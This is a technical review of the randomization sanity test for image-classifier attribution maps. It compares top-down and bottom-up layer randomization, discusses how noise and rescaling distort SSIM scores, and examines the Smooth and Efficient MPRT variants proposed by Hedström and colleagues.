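Sixt and colleagues provide stronger evidence by comparing the maps for the correct class and a random class, without randomizing any weights. Only the converging methods gave nearly identical maps. The two classes share every layer except the last, so they also share the ignored pixels, the skip connections and the large activations. If these caused the near-identical maps, the other methods should have produced them too. Noise probably lowers some of the other methods' similarity scores, so these aren't a reliable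 estimate of how similar correct maps would be. But noise in the gradient can't explain why LRP-z⁺ gives almost the same map for a cat and a dog.

Later work suggests that the last layer can strongly influence a good explanation. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze the lower part of several image networks, called the backbone, and trained only a new classification layer on top, which held less than 10 percent of the parameters. They found that how they trained this layer strongly affected the attribution maps, more than how the backbone had been trained.

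One of their demonstrations needs no training. A classifier usually turns its class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between the scores. If we add the same vector $\Delta w$ to the weights of every class, all the scores shift by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same for every input, but the attribution maps change. Suppose the backbone gives two activations, 2 from the left half of an image and 1 from the right half, and the weights are $(1, 0)$ for one class and $(0, 1)$ for another. The score of the first class is 2, all of it from the left half. After we add $(-1, 2)$ to both sets of weights, the first class has weights $(0, 2)$. Its score is still 2, but now all of it comes from the right half.

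Gairola and colleagues did this with a real network and LRP. They arranged photographs of different classes in a grid, explained the class "bighorn", and measured what share of the positive attribution fell on the bighorn sheep. The share was 65.7 percent with one classification layer and 11.9 percent with another, although the two layers gave identical predictions. The lower layers, which were the same in both cases, determined which places in the image could receive high scores, and the top layer determined which of those places counted in favor of the class.

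This is consistent with Theorem 2, which concerns the size of contributions and not their sign. It shows that comparing absolute maps can miss a lot, especially on a photograph with a single object, where the lower layers have already left only one place to highlight. A method whose backward pass discards the information from above would lose the differences seen in the grid, because it would have to give the same map, apart from a change of sign or brightness, for both classification layers and for every other animal.

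The result also complicates the randomization test, because the two classification layers make the same predictions but produce very different maps. This is defensible, since LRP explains the score and not the probability, and the two scores are different functions of the image. Still, a large change in a map doesn't prove that the network's decisions have changed, just as a small change under top-down randomization doesn't prove that the method ignores the weights.

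## 2023 to 2024: the two orders compared on the same models

Binder and colleagues suggested randomizing from the bottom up but didn't try it. Two of them, Leander Weber and Sebastian Lapuschkin, later did so with Anna Hedström and Marina Höhne. The four first presented two repairs to the randomization test in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023. The longer paper by Hedström and colleagues, from May 2024, compares the two orders in its supplement, partly to check their own procedure. Their experiments with one of the repairs, the Smooth MPRT, randomize from the bottom up, and they acknowledge that nobody had validated this order empirically.

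### The experiment

Hedström and colleagues ran both orders on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, using the trained ImageNet weights that come with the PyTorch library. VGG-16 is a plain chain of layers and ResNet-18 has skip connections, so a result that holds for both models probably doesn't depend on skip connections alone.

Their paper covers ten attribution methods: the gradient, Saliency, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, LRP-ε, LRP-z⁺ and GradientSHAP, which averages gradients at random points between a baseline and the input. They used 20 steps for Integrated Gradients, 20 noisy copies for SmoothGrad and 5 samples for GradientSHAP. They applied each LRP rule to all layers instead of mixing rules, so their LRP-z⁺ is the version that Sixt and colleagues had proved to be nearly insensitive to the upper layers of a deep network.

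They divided each map by the square root of its mean squared score, kept the signs for most methods, and measured similarity using only SSIM.

Each run started with the trained network and ended with a fully random one, so the two curves for each method should differ only at the intermediate stages.

### Similarity falls faster from the bottom up

Hedström and colleagues first checked that both orders disrupt the network. In all four runs, randomizing one layer reduced accuracy to about 0.001, the level expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

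The attribution maps didn't change equally fast. SSIM tended to drop more quickly in the bottom-up runs, and every method had a lower area under its curve, which Hedström and colleagues count as better performance. The methods also scored closer to each other. Guided Backpropagation and LRP-z⁺, which seemed almost unaffected by the weights in the top-down runs, now appeared to depend on them. (The caption of the plot calls both sets of panels top-down, but the lower panels are labeled "Bottom-Up", and the text agrees with the label.)

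The methods still differed considerably. In the bottom-up runs used as a reference for the Smooth MPRT, the largest SSIM gap between any two methods was about 0.38 on VGG-16 and 0.50 on ResNet-18.

Some of the difference between the orders may come from how SSIM handles signs. Random output weights bring the expected signed rank correlation to zero at the first top-down step, but they don't necessarily do the same to SSIM. Take a patch with a mean score of 2 and a variance of 1, and reverse the sign of every score in it. Ignoring the small constants, the two factors of SSIM become

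$$\frac{2 \cdot 2 \cdot (-2)}{2^2 + (-2)^2} = -1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{2 \cdot (-1)}{1 + 1} = -1$$

and their product is 1. SSIM therefore rates the reversed patch as identical to the original, although all its evidence for the class has become evidence against it. The effect is strongest for methods whose scores have the same sign over a whole patch. It's weaker for a grainy gradient map, where the patch averages are close to zero. Randomizing the bottom layer usually changes the pattern and not just the sign, so this quirk should raise top-down scores more than bottom-up ones. It may also help explain why Adebayo and colleagues got high SSIM scores for Integrated Gradients while the signed rank correlation was zero, since they too had kept the signs for SSIM.

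### Scores change more than rankings

Hedström and colleagues write in the supplement that the ranking of the methods seems "only slightly affected" by the order. In the discussion section, they cite the supplement as evidence that the order "influences" how the test ranks methods.

The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since even a slight influence counts as one, but a reader who sees only the discussion will probably expect a larger effect than the supplement reports. The order of randomization changes the scores a lot but the ranking only a little. For example, if three methods have areas of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 under top-down randomization and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 under bottom-up, every score has fallen by more than half but the ranking is the same.

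Hedström and colleagues suspect that the ranking stays stable because SSIM is sensitive to noise and so favors the same noisy methods in either order. If so, reversing the order doesn't resolve the conflict with occlusion tests that Binder and colleagues started from, since a ranking that hardly changes must still disagree with those tests in most places. Bottom-up randomization improves the scores of Guided Backpropagation and LRP-z⁺, but mostly not their ranks.

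One would also expect the lower scores under either account of the top-down failures. Binder and colleagues argue that random upper layers leave part of a good explanation intact, while Nie and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues had argued that Guided Backpropagation and LRP-z⁺ are almost insensitive to the upper layers. The scores therefore can't show that the top-down test was unfair to these methods.

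### Attributions for a layer inside the network

To find out why scores are lower in the bottom-up order, Hedström and colleagues explained the outputs of single layers. An attribution method can explain the output of any layer $l$, not only the final class score. They computed the LRP-ε explanation $e_l$ of that output in the trained network, then randomized either the bottom layer alone or the top layer alone and computed the explanation again as $\hat e_l$.

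They sorted the original attribution values by absolute size into 100 bins of equal width to examine weak and strong attributions separately. For each bin, they averaged the change, $|\hat e_l - e_l|$. They did this for one intermediate layer and the output layer of each network.

Randomizing the bottom layer changed the explanations of both layers. Randomizing the top layer changed only the output layer's explanation, and changed it less than randomizing the bottom layer did. Hedström and colleagues conclude that bottom-up randomization affects the model's reasoning more than top-down randomization does.

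The result for the intermediate layer doesn't support this conclusion, because nothing else could have happened. The output of layer $l$ is

$$f_l \circ f_{l-1} \circ \dots \circ f_1(x)$$

which doesn't include the top layer. Replacing the top layer's weights leaves this function exactly as it was, so any deterministic attribution method will give exactly the same explanation of it. This would be true even if the top layer mattered more to the prediction than all the others together.

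The result for the output layer is the informative part because it could have gone either way. But the size of the change depends on the scale of the random weights. In the three-pixel network from the previous section, the original gradient × input map is $(2, 1, 0)$. Random output weights of −0.5 and 0.8 change it to $(-1, 0.8, 0)$, a total change of $3 + 0.2 + 0 = 3.2$. The random first layer gives $(-0.1, 0.4, 1.4)$, a total change of $2.1 + 0.6 + 1.4 = 4.1$, so randomizing the bottom layer appears to do more damage. Doubling the random output weights changes their map to $(-2, 1.6, 0)$ and raises the total change to 4.6, so the top layer now appears to matter more, even though the pixels keep the same order of importance.

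Researchers choose this scale differently. Binder and colleagues used a common initialization scheme that adapts the spread to each unit's number of inputs, while Adebayo and colleagues fixed the spread for their small network. Hedström and colleagues don't mention rescaling the maps for the binned analysis. A comparison of rescaled maps would have been more convincing.

The analysis also uses only LRP-ε, which Sixt and colleagues had found to be sensitive to the upper layers, so it can't explain why Guided Backpropagation and LRP-z⁺ change so readily when the bottom layer is random.

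### Chance accuracy and the pixels behind it

Hedström and colleagues argue that a robust test should fully randomize the model's output, because otherwise one cannot expect a faithful explanation to change. They take the drop in accuracy to confirm that both orders disrupt the model enough. But accuracy measures only how often the correct class gets the highest score, so a network can lose all its accuracy and still respond to the same pixels.

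Suppose we shuffle the rows of the output layer's weight matrix, so that the "junco" score is now computed with the weights learned for "golf ball". The network still computes the same 1,000 scores, but nearly every score has the wrong label. Accuracy falls to about 0.001, as it did in the experiment. A faithful map for "junco" should now look like the old map for "golf ball". On a photograph that shows only a bird, the two maps may highlight much the same region, because most of the features are there.

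Accuracy also can't distinguish between the two orders, because it fell to chance after one step in both, while the SSIM curves differed a lot. VGG-16 has 16 layers with weights, so accuracy provides no information about the remaining 15 steps.

The class scores contain more information. They stayed correlated with the original scores when Binder and colleagues randomized single layers inside a ResNet-34, but randomizing the output layer makes the expected correlation zero because the new weights are independent of the old ones. Judged by the scores, the network's output is therefore fully random after the first top-down step. Information about places in the image survives this step. Bottom-up randomization may remove more of it, but we can't confirm this from the accuracy or the class scores.

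A direct check would be to change the pixels and observe the output. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which proposes an attribution method based on game theory, incidentally includes such a check. Its randomization test covers LIME and KernelSHAP, which hide superpixels (small groups of similar neighboring pixels) and record how the output changes. On a fully random ResNet-50, both methods returned constant maps because the output no longer depended on the superpixels.

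So at least one fully random network responds to no specific part of the image, and a correct map of it would be blank. But a nearly blank gradient or LRP map no longer looks blank after rescaling, because dividing $(0.002, 0.001, 0)$ and $(2, 1, 0)$ by their root mean square gives the same result. If the network's response has almost vanished, the similarity score compares the original map with whatever pattern remains in the very small values.

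Hiding superpixels at each stage of randomization, in both orders, would show how much a correct explanation should have changed by that stage. Hedström and colleagues do not report this measurement. Without it, a lower SSIM in the bottom-up run may mean that the network's use of the image changed more, that the explanation method is especially sensitive to the bottom layer, or both.

### Why the bottom-up test is easier to pass

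Randomizing the top layer leaves every activation below it unchanged, so a map can change only if the method sends information back from the top layer. If we randomize the bottom layer instead, almost every activation in the network changes. Nearly any method that uses activations, from any layer, will then produce a different map, however it uses the weights in higher layers. All methods should therefore get lower scores in the bottom-up order, as they did in the experiment.

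A method can pass even if it ignores the class and uses only the first layer. One extreme example scores each pixel by its value times the sum of the absolute weights that connect it to the first-layer units. In the network with three pixels, the trained first-layer weights are $(2, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$ and every pixel value is 1, so this method gives $(2, 1, 0)$, which happens to be the same map that gradient × input gives. We can now test both methods with the random weights from before.

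| Random weights | Gradient × input | Signed rank correlation | First-layer method | Signed rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 0) | | (2, 1, 0) | |
| Output layer only | (−1, 0.8, 0) | −0.5 | (2, 1, 0) | 1 |
| First layer only | (−0.1, 0.4, 1.4) | −1 | (0.7, 0.8, 1.4) | −1 |
| Both layers | (−0.47, 0.58, −0.05) | −0.5 | (0.7, 0.8, 1.4) | −1 |

In a bottom-up run, the first-layer method scores −1 at both steps, while gradient × input scores −1 and then −0.5, so the method that ignores most of the network has the lower curve. This is only one random draw, and averages over many draws would be closer. But no number of bottom-up draws would show that the first-layer method ignores the later layers, because its map changes at the first step in nearly all of them. Randomizing only the output layer reveals this flaw immediately.

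The later steps don't help either, because every remaining trained layer receives input that has passed through random filters. If the similarity score is already near its floor after the first step, randomizing the upper layers can't lower it much further, so a flat curve from the second step on doesn't show how much the method depends on those layers, if at all.

One could instead compare each map with the one from the previous step. The score would then measure whether the map depends on the weights of the layer just randomized. But that layer was already receiving scrambled inputs, so many of its units may have been stuck on or off for every image. A method may therefore be more or less sensitive to the layer than it would be in the intact network.

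Top-down randomization has the reverse limitation. It tests the upper layers under realistic conditions, because they receive normal inputs until they are randomized. But once the score reaches its floor, as the gradient's signed rank correlation does at the first step, later steps provide little information about the lower layers.

### How to interpret a pass or a failure

A change in the map therefore supports different conclusions in different versions of the test, and so does the absence of one.

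| Scheme | If the map changes (pass) | If the map stays similar (failure) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-down | A change at the first step shows that the map depends on the output layer's weights. If the map changes only in the last steps, it depends on the lower layers and possibly on no others. | The method ignores the layers randomized so far, or the trained layers below still correctly determine which pixels can matter. |
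| Bottom-up | A change at the first step shows that the map depends on the bottom layer or on activations that the bottom layer affects. The method may ignore the upper layers completely. | The map reflects the photograph or the architecture more than the learned filters, or the image leaves only one plausible place to highlight. |
| Independent | The map depends on the randomized layer, or on signals in other layers that this layer affects. | The method ignores the layer, or the layer contributes little to the output. |
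| Full | The map depends on learned weights somewhere in the network. | The map doesn't show what the network has learned, or trained and random networks both respond to the same object. |

These interpretations assume that the maps are not simply noisy, because noise alone can produce a change in any row.

Bottom-up randomization is easy to pass, so a failure should count heavily against a method. A method that fails gives a similar map even though almost every activation in the network has changed. A pass is weak evidence that a method depends on learned parameters, especially those in the upper layers, which combine simple features into evidence for one class or another. Top-down randomization is harder to pass without using the upper layers, but there are more possible reasons for a failure that don't reflect a fault in the method.

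Two of the innocent explanations in the table depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* showed that Guided Backpropagation passes or fails a comparison with a random network depending on the task, so researchers should avoid drawing conclusions from photographs of a single centered object. A faithful method's map can change more on a photograph with a cat and a dog.

When randomizing a single layer barely changes an explanation map, the layer may have mattered little to the network's decisions, and researchers can check whether it did. *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* (2024) randomizes one layer of an image network at a time and measures how much the network's decisions change over 10,000 ImageNet images. If the decisions stay largely the same, the layer's learned parameters contributed little, and a faithful map need not change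 much. If the decisions change and the map doesn't, the explanation method has probably missed something. This second inference is riskier, because randomizing the output layer can change every decision while the network still responds to the same parts of the image.

The same study averages over three random draws because, for a few layers in certain models, the measured importance had a standard error of up to 45 percent between draws. It also leaves the normalization layers trained, because resetting them can disturb how signals travel through the network. Adebayo and colleagues also reset the normalization variables, so "randomizing a layer" may refer to different procedures in different studies.

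Hedström and colleagues found that full randomization changed the output of every method they tested to some degree, and they conclude that all of them pass the binary test. This includes Guided Backpropagation, which is consistent with the correction Adebayo and colleagues made to their own result. The standard is lenient, since a method passes whether its map loses its structure or only becomes slightly blurred.

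### A comparison without a known replication

Hedström and colleagues present the comparison as an initial examination and write that more empirical studies are needed to validate bottom-up randomization. No known later study has repeated the comparison.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* applies the test to a transformer-based network, following the 2018 procedure and starting from the output side. *Playing the network backward* also randomizes from the top down and tabulates the similarity only for the fully random network. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) extends its sanity checks to two pretrained vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, but these checks randomize the weights or shuffle the input pixels and do not compare layer orders.

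The evidence on the two orders comes from two convolutional networks, one dataset and one similarity measure. Vision transformers would be a useful next case because they should sharpen the contrast between the orders. A standard vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector with a single learned layer, which no skip connection bypasses. Every block above that layer has skip connections. Randomizing the bottom layer would therefore scramble everything the rest of the network receives from the image, while randomized blocks above it would still let the vectors from below pass through. If that is right, similarity should collapse at the first bottom-up step for almost any method, and the rest of the curve would contain even less information than it does for VGG-16.

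## How noisy explanations score well, and the Smooth MPRT

Reversing the order of randomization changes which layers are random at each stage, but not how the test compares the maps. Noisy explanations have an advantage in any test where lower similarity means a better score. If a map is mostly erratic pixel-to-pixel variation, almost any change to the network replaces one erratic pattern with another, and the similarity score falls to nearly zero. This looks like strong dependence on the learned weights.

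### Unrelated patches get the lowest scores

Binder and colleagues prove this for SSIM in their Theorem 1. Take a patch of the original map $A$ and the matching patch of the randomized network's map $B$, and treat the scores in them as random variables with fixed means. Assume also that their covariance $\sigma_{AB}$ is not negative. The expected SSIM, in absolute value, is then lowest when the covariance is zero, and this minimum is at most

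$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

The covariance appears only in the factor of SSIM that compares patterns, $(2\sigma_{AB} + C_2)/(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2)$, which is smallest at $\sigma_{AB} = 0$. The other factor compares the patch means, and its absolute value can't exceed 1 because $2|m_A m_B| \le m_A^2 + m_B^2$.

If $C_2 = 0.0009$, a common setting for scores that span a range of 1, and both patches have a variance of 0.01, the bound is $0.0009/0.0209$, or about 0.043. Two patches with the same pattern would have a covariance of 0.01 and a pattern factor of 1. A method can therefore score near the bottom of the scale by producing unrelated patches, which requires no information about the network.

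The assumption about the covariance matters little. Without it, the absolute SSIM can reach exactly zero, but it does so at a covariance of $-C_2/2$. In the example, that is a correlation of −0.045, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

Real maps usually contain both structure and noise. Suppose two maps share a pattern with a variance of 0.01, which randomization leaves intact, and each map also has its own noise. Without the noise, the pattern factor is 1. Noise with a variance of 0.01 lowers it to 0.51, and noise with a variance of 0.03 lowers it to 0.26. A ranking by SSIM would therefore put the noisiest version first, even though it depends on the weights no more than the others do. Binder and colleagues warn that researchers who tune an attribution method's settings to score well on the test may end up selecting for noise. They consider it problematic to rank methods by their scores,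 because the test can't separate the effect of randomization from the amount of noise in a map.

### How random maps score on different measures

Adebayo and colleagues had also compared gradient maps with noise in 2018, but to find out whether high similarity scores were meaningful. They compared maps from two other methods with noise too, and random maps with each other.

| Maps compared | Average SSIM |
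|---|---|
| Gradient and Gaussian noise | 0.00027 |
| Integrated Gradients and Gaussian noise | 0.00018 |
| Gradient × input and Gaussian noise | 0.00023 |
| Two maps of Gaussian noise | 0.00023 |
| Two maps of uniform noise | 0.00076 |

High scores evidently don't arise by chance. But this also means that a method that returned fresh Gaussian noise each time would score about 0.0002 at every stage of the test, which is lower, and so better, than the score of any method whose maps keep some of their structure. These averages are well below the 0.043 in the example, partly because the patch means of noise are positive as often as negative, so the factor that compares them also averages close to zero.

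Another similarity measure wouldn't solve the problem. Binder and colleagues show that the Spearman rank correlation, too, is lowest at zero covariance, if one again excludes negative values. They also consider the mean squared difference between two maps, for which a high value means a large change. If we divide each map by its root mean square, $a$ for $A$ and $b$ for $B$, the expected difference is

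$$E\left[\left(\frac{A}{a} - \frac{B}{b}\right)^2\right] = 2 - \frac{2\,E[AB]}{ab}$$

This measure is 0 for identical maps and 2 for unrelated maps with a mean of zero. In their top-down experiments, Binder and colleagues found values close to 2 for the gradient and Integrated Gradients, which they interpreted as a possible sign of noise.

If the maps kept their signs, these values have a simpler explanation. The symmetry of the random output weights brings the expected signed rank correlation to zero at the first top-down step. It also makes $E[AB]$ average zero over many draws, so the expected squared difference is exactly 2 from that step on, however smooth the maps are. The theorem about the squared difference still holds, but these values are weak evidence that the maps are noisy.

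### Why gradients resemble noise

Better evidence comes from research on why deep networks are hard to train. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) examined ReLU networks with random weights. Their simplest networks take one number, return one number, and have 200 units in each hidden layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

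With one hidden layer, the gradient at an input is the sum of the output weights of the units that are on. As the input increases, units switch on one after another, and each adds a random weight to the sum, so the gradient follows a random walk and is similar at neighboring inputs. With 24 layers, the gradient looked like white noise, in which neighboring values are unrelated. Balduzzi and colleagues call this gradient shattering.

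They explain it by counting paths through the network. The gradient is a sum over all paths from the input to the output whose units are on, and each path contributes the product of its weights. When the weights are independent and average zero, different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradients at two inputs are correlated only to the extent that the inputs share active paths. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input switches on half the units in a layer and that a quarter of the units are on for both. Half of one input's active units are then also active for the other. Each further layer halves the share of common paths, and after $L$ layers the correlation is

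$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{1}{2^L}$$

This is about 0.03 for 5 layers and 0.001 for 10. Skip connections slow the decline because they let signals bypass layers. In residual networks that also normalize signals between layers, the correlation falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$. For such a network with 100 layers and each block's output scaled by 0.1, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7. Balduzzi and colleagues found the same contrast in convolutional networks with up to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs.

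Binder and colleagues cite this work to explain why gradient methods score so well in randomization tests. The link is plausible but indirect. The theory describes networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns, so the trained network's attribution map may be less noisy than the formula suggests. The theory also concerns the correlation between gradients at different inputs, whereas the graininess of an attribution map depends on how values differ between neighboring pixels in one input.

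The theory applies more directly to small changes in a photograph. Two slightly different versions will share more than half their active units. But even if they share 90 percent in every layer, the same calculation gives a correlation between their gradients of only $0.9^{16}$, or 0.19, after 16 random layers. A barely visible change can therefore produce a very different gradient.

Gradient × input contains this noise. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad contain less of it because they average many gradients. LRP-z⁺ and Guided Backpropagation are probably smoother because they pass on only positive signals. Changing a few terms usually changes a sum of positive terms by a small proportion, but it can flip the sign of a sum of many positive and negative terms.

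### How one pixel can change the scale of a map

The way researchers rescale the maps adds another source of error. Binder and colleagues object to scaling by the most extreme pixel, as the 2018 paper did, because the maximum of a sample, unlike its other quantiles, doesn't settle down to a finite value as the sample grows. For normally distributed scores, it tends to infinity. More generally, the variance of an estimated quantile is about

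$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n\,f(q_p)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of scores and $f(q_p)$ is their density at the quantile $q_p$. (The supplement by Binder and colleagues omits the square, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) Few scores lie near the extremes, so the density there is low and the variance high.

In a map of 224 by 224 pixels with a root mean square of 1, raising the largest score from 5 to 50 makes all the other scores ten times smaller after division by the maximum, but only about 2 percent smaller after division by the root mean square.

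The effect on SSIM can be large, because the constant $C_2$ doesn't shrink with the scores. Dividing the scores by 5 gives a typical patch variance of 0.04 and a bound of 0.011 for unrelated patches. Dividing by 50 gives a variance of 0.0004 and a bound of 0.53, so two unrelated maps with one extreme pixel each could seem fairly similar. Noise generally lowers SSIM, but rescaling by the maximum can raise it again for some maps and not for others, which makes methods even harder to compare.

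Dividing by the root mean square avoids most of this. Binder and colleagues prefer it to the more common standard deviation, which measures distance from the map's average score, a value with no particular meaning for an explanation. They accept dividing by the maximum for displaying maps, since a picture needs a fixed range of colors. But no choice of scale removes the advantage of noise, because rescaling two uncorrelated maps leaves them uncorrelated.

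### The Smooth MPRT

Hedström and colleagues try to remove the noise itself. Their Smooth MPRT adds random noise to the input $N$ times, explains each noisy copy and averages the maps before comparing them:

$$\hat q = \rho\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Phi(f, x + \eta_i, y),\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Phi(\hat f, x + \eta_i, y)\right), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The trained network $f$ and the randomized network $\hat f$ receive the same noisy copies. The similarity measure $\rho$ is SSIM, and the randomization runs from the bottom up.

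The averaging idea comes from SmoothGrad, but here it is part of the test, so it applies to every attribution method. In the earlier example with a noise variance of 0.03, averaging 50 maps with independent noise would cut the variance to 0.0006 and raise the score from 0.26 to 0.95. A method without noise would still score 1. The gap between the two methods, which came entirely from noise, would shrink from 0.74 to 0.05.

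Hedström and colleagues tried $N$ = 1, 20, 50 and 300. The areas under the curves changed sharply up to 50 copies, especially for gradient-based methods, and only slightly from there to 300. They recommend 50 as a compromise between accuracy and computing time.

The noise level is less clear. They give the standard deviation as $0.2/(x_{\max} - x_{\min})$, where $x_{\max} - x_{\min}$ is the range of the input values, and say that they follow the SmoothGrad heuristic. But that heuristic sets σ as a fraction of the range, so a level of 0.2 should mean $\sigma = 0.2\,(x_{\max} - x_{\min})$. The two agree only if the range is 1. With the usual PyTorch preprocessing for ImageNet networks, the range is almost 5, so the printed formula gives a σ of about 0.04 and the heuristic gives about 0.95. The formula is probably an error in the paper, but anyone repeating the experiment should check the code.

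### How much of the gap between methods is noise

Hedström and colleagues compared the Smooth MPRT with the ordinary bottom-up test for seven attribution methods, using the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. Gradient-based methods such as Saliency and SmoothGrad did worse after averaging, with much higher SSIM scores. The scores of modified backpropagation methods such as LRP-z⁺ and Guided Backpropagation barely changed. One would expect this pattern if noise had artificially improved the gradient methods' scores in the ordinary test.

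The methods still differed almost as much as before, however.

| Network | Largest SSIM gap, ordinary test | Largest SSIM gap, Smooth MPRT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | about 0.38 | about 0.34 | about 11% |
| ResNet-18 | about 0.50 | about 0.46 | about 8% |

On these figures, noise explains roughly a tenth of the largest gap. The rest could come from real differences in how the methods use the weights, SSIM's treatment of signs, or noise that averaging doesn't remove. Noise alone therefore seems too small to explain the conflict between randomization and occlusion tests. However, that conflict appeared under top-down randomization, and nobody has run the Smooth MPRT in that order.

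The estimate is rough because the largest gap depends on only two methods, which Hedström and colleagues don't name. If neither is noisy, the gap between them would hardly shrink even if noise explained most of the differences among the other five. This is a real possibility because the gradient methods' scores rose strongly. If the noisiest method had been at the bottom of the gap and a steady method at the top, the gap should have closed by as much as the noisy method's score rose.

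Shattering also predicts that averaging should close more of the gap for VGG-16 than for ResNet-18, because VGG-16 has no skip connections and its gradients should therefore be noisier. But both gaps shrank by about 0.04. This result doesn't support the shattering explanation, though one pair of rounded figures per network is too little evidence to refute it.

SmoothGrad's higher score is also hard to attribute to noise removal alone, because its maps were already averages over 20 noisy copies, at half the noise level that the Smooth MPRT uses. Either averaging over 20 copies had left a lot of noise in the maps, or the stronger noise added to the photographs changed what the maps show. A map averaged over many noisy photographs describes how the network responds to noisy photographs in general, and trained and random networks may respond to these more similarly than they do to the original.

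### Limits of the averaging

Averaging reduces the noise in a method's maps relative to the signal only if the maps share a stable pattern. The average of 50 maps of independent Gaussian noise is fainter Gaussian noise, and dividing it by its root mean square restores its original strength. Its covariance with any other map is still zero. A method that returned such maps would score as well in the Smooth MPRT as in the ordinary test, so a low score still doesn't prove that a method depends on the weights.

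The test also takes a lot of computation. A full run on VGG-16 covers the trained network and 16 stages of randomization, so 50 copies of a photograph require 850 maps. Integrated Gradients with 20 steps needs 17,000 gradient evaluations for these maps, compared with 340 in the ordinary test.

Researchers also have to choose σ and $N$, and both can affect the result. Because gradient methods are most sensitive to $N$, a team that uses 20 copies may rank the methods differently from one that uses 50. Hedström and colleagues add that it may be impossible to tune these settings for some kinds of data, such as climate data. Noise that looks harmless on a photograph could make a temperature record physically implausible.

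For the plain gradient, the averaged map is by definition a SmoothGrad map, apart from any difference in how signs are handled, so the Smooth MPRT tests SmoothGrad instead of the gradient. For SmoothGrad, with 20 noisy copies in the method and 50 in the test, each map is an average of 1,000 gradients. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that the test blurs the distinction between methods like SmoothGrad and the simpler methods they build on.

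They also make the more basic objection that noisiness may be a real property of an attribution method. Removing the noise before the evaluation could then give scores that don't represent how the method performs in practice, since someone who uses the plain gradient will see the noisy map. This is a good reason to report how noisy a method is, but it doesn't justify the ordinary test, which counts noise in a method's favor. A researcher who wants noise to count against a method would do better to measure it separately, for example by how much the map changes between noisy copies of the same photograph while the network stays fixed.

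## Full randomization and the Efficient MPRT

The Smooth MPRT still requires a researcher to choose a layer order and a similarity measure. The Efficient MPRT, the other fix by Hedström and colleagues, removes both choices. It compares the trained network only with a fully random one, so there is no need to choose between top-down and bottom-up. It then measures how much more complex the random network's explanation map is than the trained network's.

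### Entropy in place of similarity

To measure the complexity of a map $e$, one sorts its scores into $B$ bins of equal width, counts the scores in each bin and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram:

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_{j} c_j}$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of pixels in bin $i$, and empty bins contribute nothing. The entropy is zero if every score lies in the same bin. It reaches its maximum, $\log B$, if all bins contain the same number of scores. The result of the test is the relative rise in entropy after full randomization:

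$$\hat q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

A higher value counts as better, zero means that the complexity hasn't changed, and a negative value means that the map has become simpler.

Take a map of eight pixels and four bins. In the trained network's map, five pixels have scores near zero and the other three are spread over the remaining bins, so the counts are (5, 1, 1, 1). The entropy is

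$$\tfrac58 \log \tfrac85 + 3 \cdot \tfrac18 \log 8 \approx 1.07$$

After randomization, the scores are spread evenly, with counts of (2, 2, 2, 2) and an entropy of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. The relative rise in entropy is 0.29.

Hedström and colleagues reason that a fully random network is less certain about the class, so the entropy of its class probabilities rises. A faithful explanation of such a network should then contain less information, which they take a rise in the explanation's histogram entropy to indicate. They used 100 histogram bins because that number worked well across tasks, after two standard statistical rules for choosing it had given inconsistent results.

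The test is also much cheaper than the other versions, because it needs only two maps per photograph.

The Efficient MPRT also avoids rewarding pure noise. A method that returned fresh random numbers would score about zero, because its histogram would barely change after randomization. A method that returned the input image would score exactly zero. Both methods are useless, but SSIM gives the first almost the lowest possible similarity and the second the highest.

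### Ten methods and a random control

Hedström and colleagues ran the Efficient MPRT on the ten attribution methods from their other experiments, plus a control that draws every pixel's score at random from a uniform distribution. They used 300 randomly chosen ImageNet images for VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They also trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, where it reached 98.14 and 87.44 percent accuracy. For these experiments they used 1,000 images from each dataset.

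No method ranked first on every dataset and network. The ranking also differed a lot from the ordinary test's. Guided Backpropagation, which Adebayo and colleagues had rejected, ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

The random control ranked lower than in the ordinary test, as it should, but in some settings LRP-ε, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below it by a small margin. Since the control should score about zero, those methods must have averaged about zero or slightly less. By this measure, their maps became no more complex after full randomization.

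Hedström and colleagues also plotted the entropy of each method's maps as they randomized the networks from the bottom up. Even at the end of the randomization, no method reached the theoretical maximum of $\log 100 \approx 4.61$ for 100 bins. They treat this maximum as perfect faithfulness and conclude that all ten methods do badly in absolute terms.

That conclusion is too harsh, because entropy reaches its maximum only when the histogram is flat, and random scores don't generally produce a flat histogram. A map of 224 by 224 independent draws from a normal distribution has an entropy of only about 3.9, since most of the scores fall in the middle bins. A non-random map whose scores rise evenly from left to right comes very close to the maximum.

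On MNIST, some methods can't get anywhere near 4.61. Gradient × input gives every black pixel a score of zero under any weights (unless the preprocessing shifts black away from zero). If 80 percent of the pixels are black, the entropy can't exceed

$$0.8 \log\tfrac{1}{0.8} + 0.2 \log\tfrac{1}{0.2} + 0.2 \log 99 \approx 1.42$$

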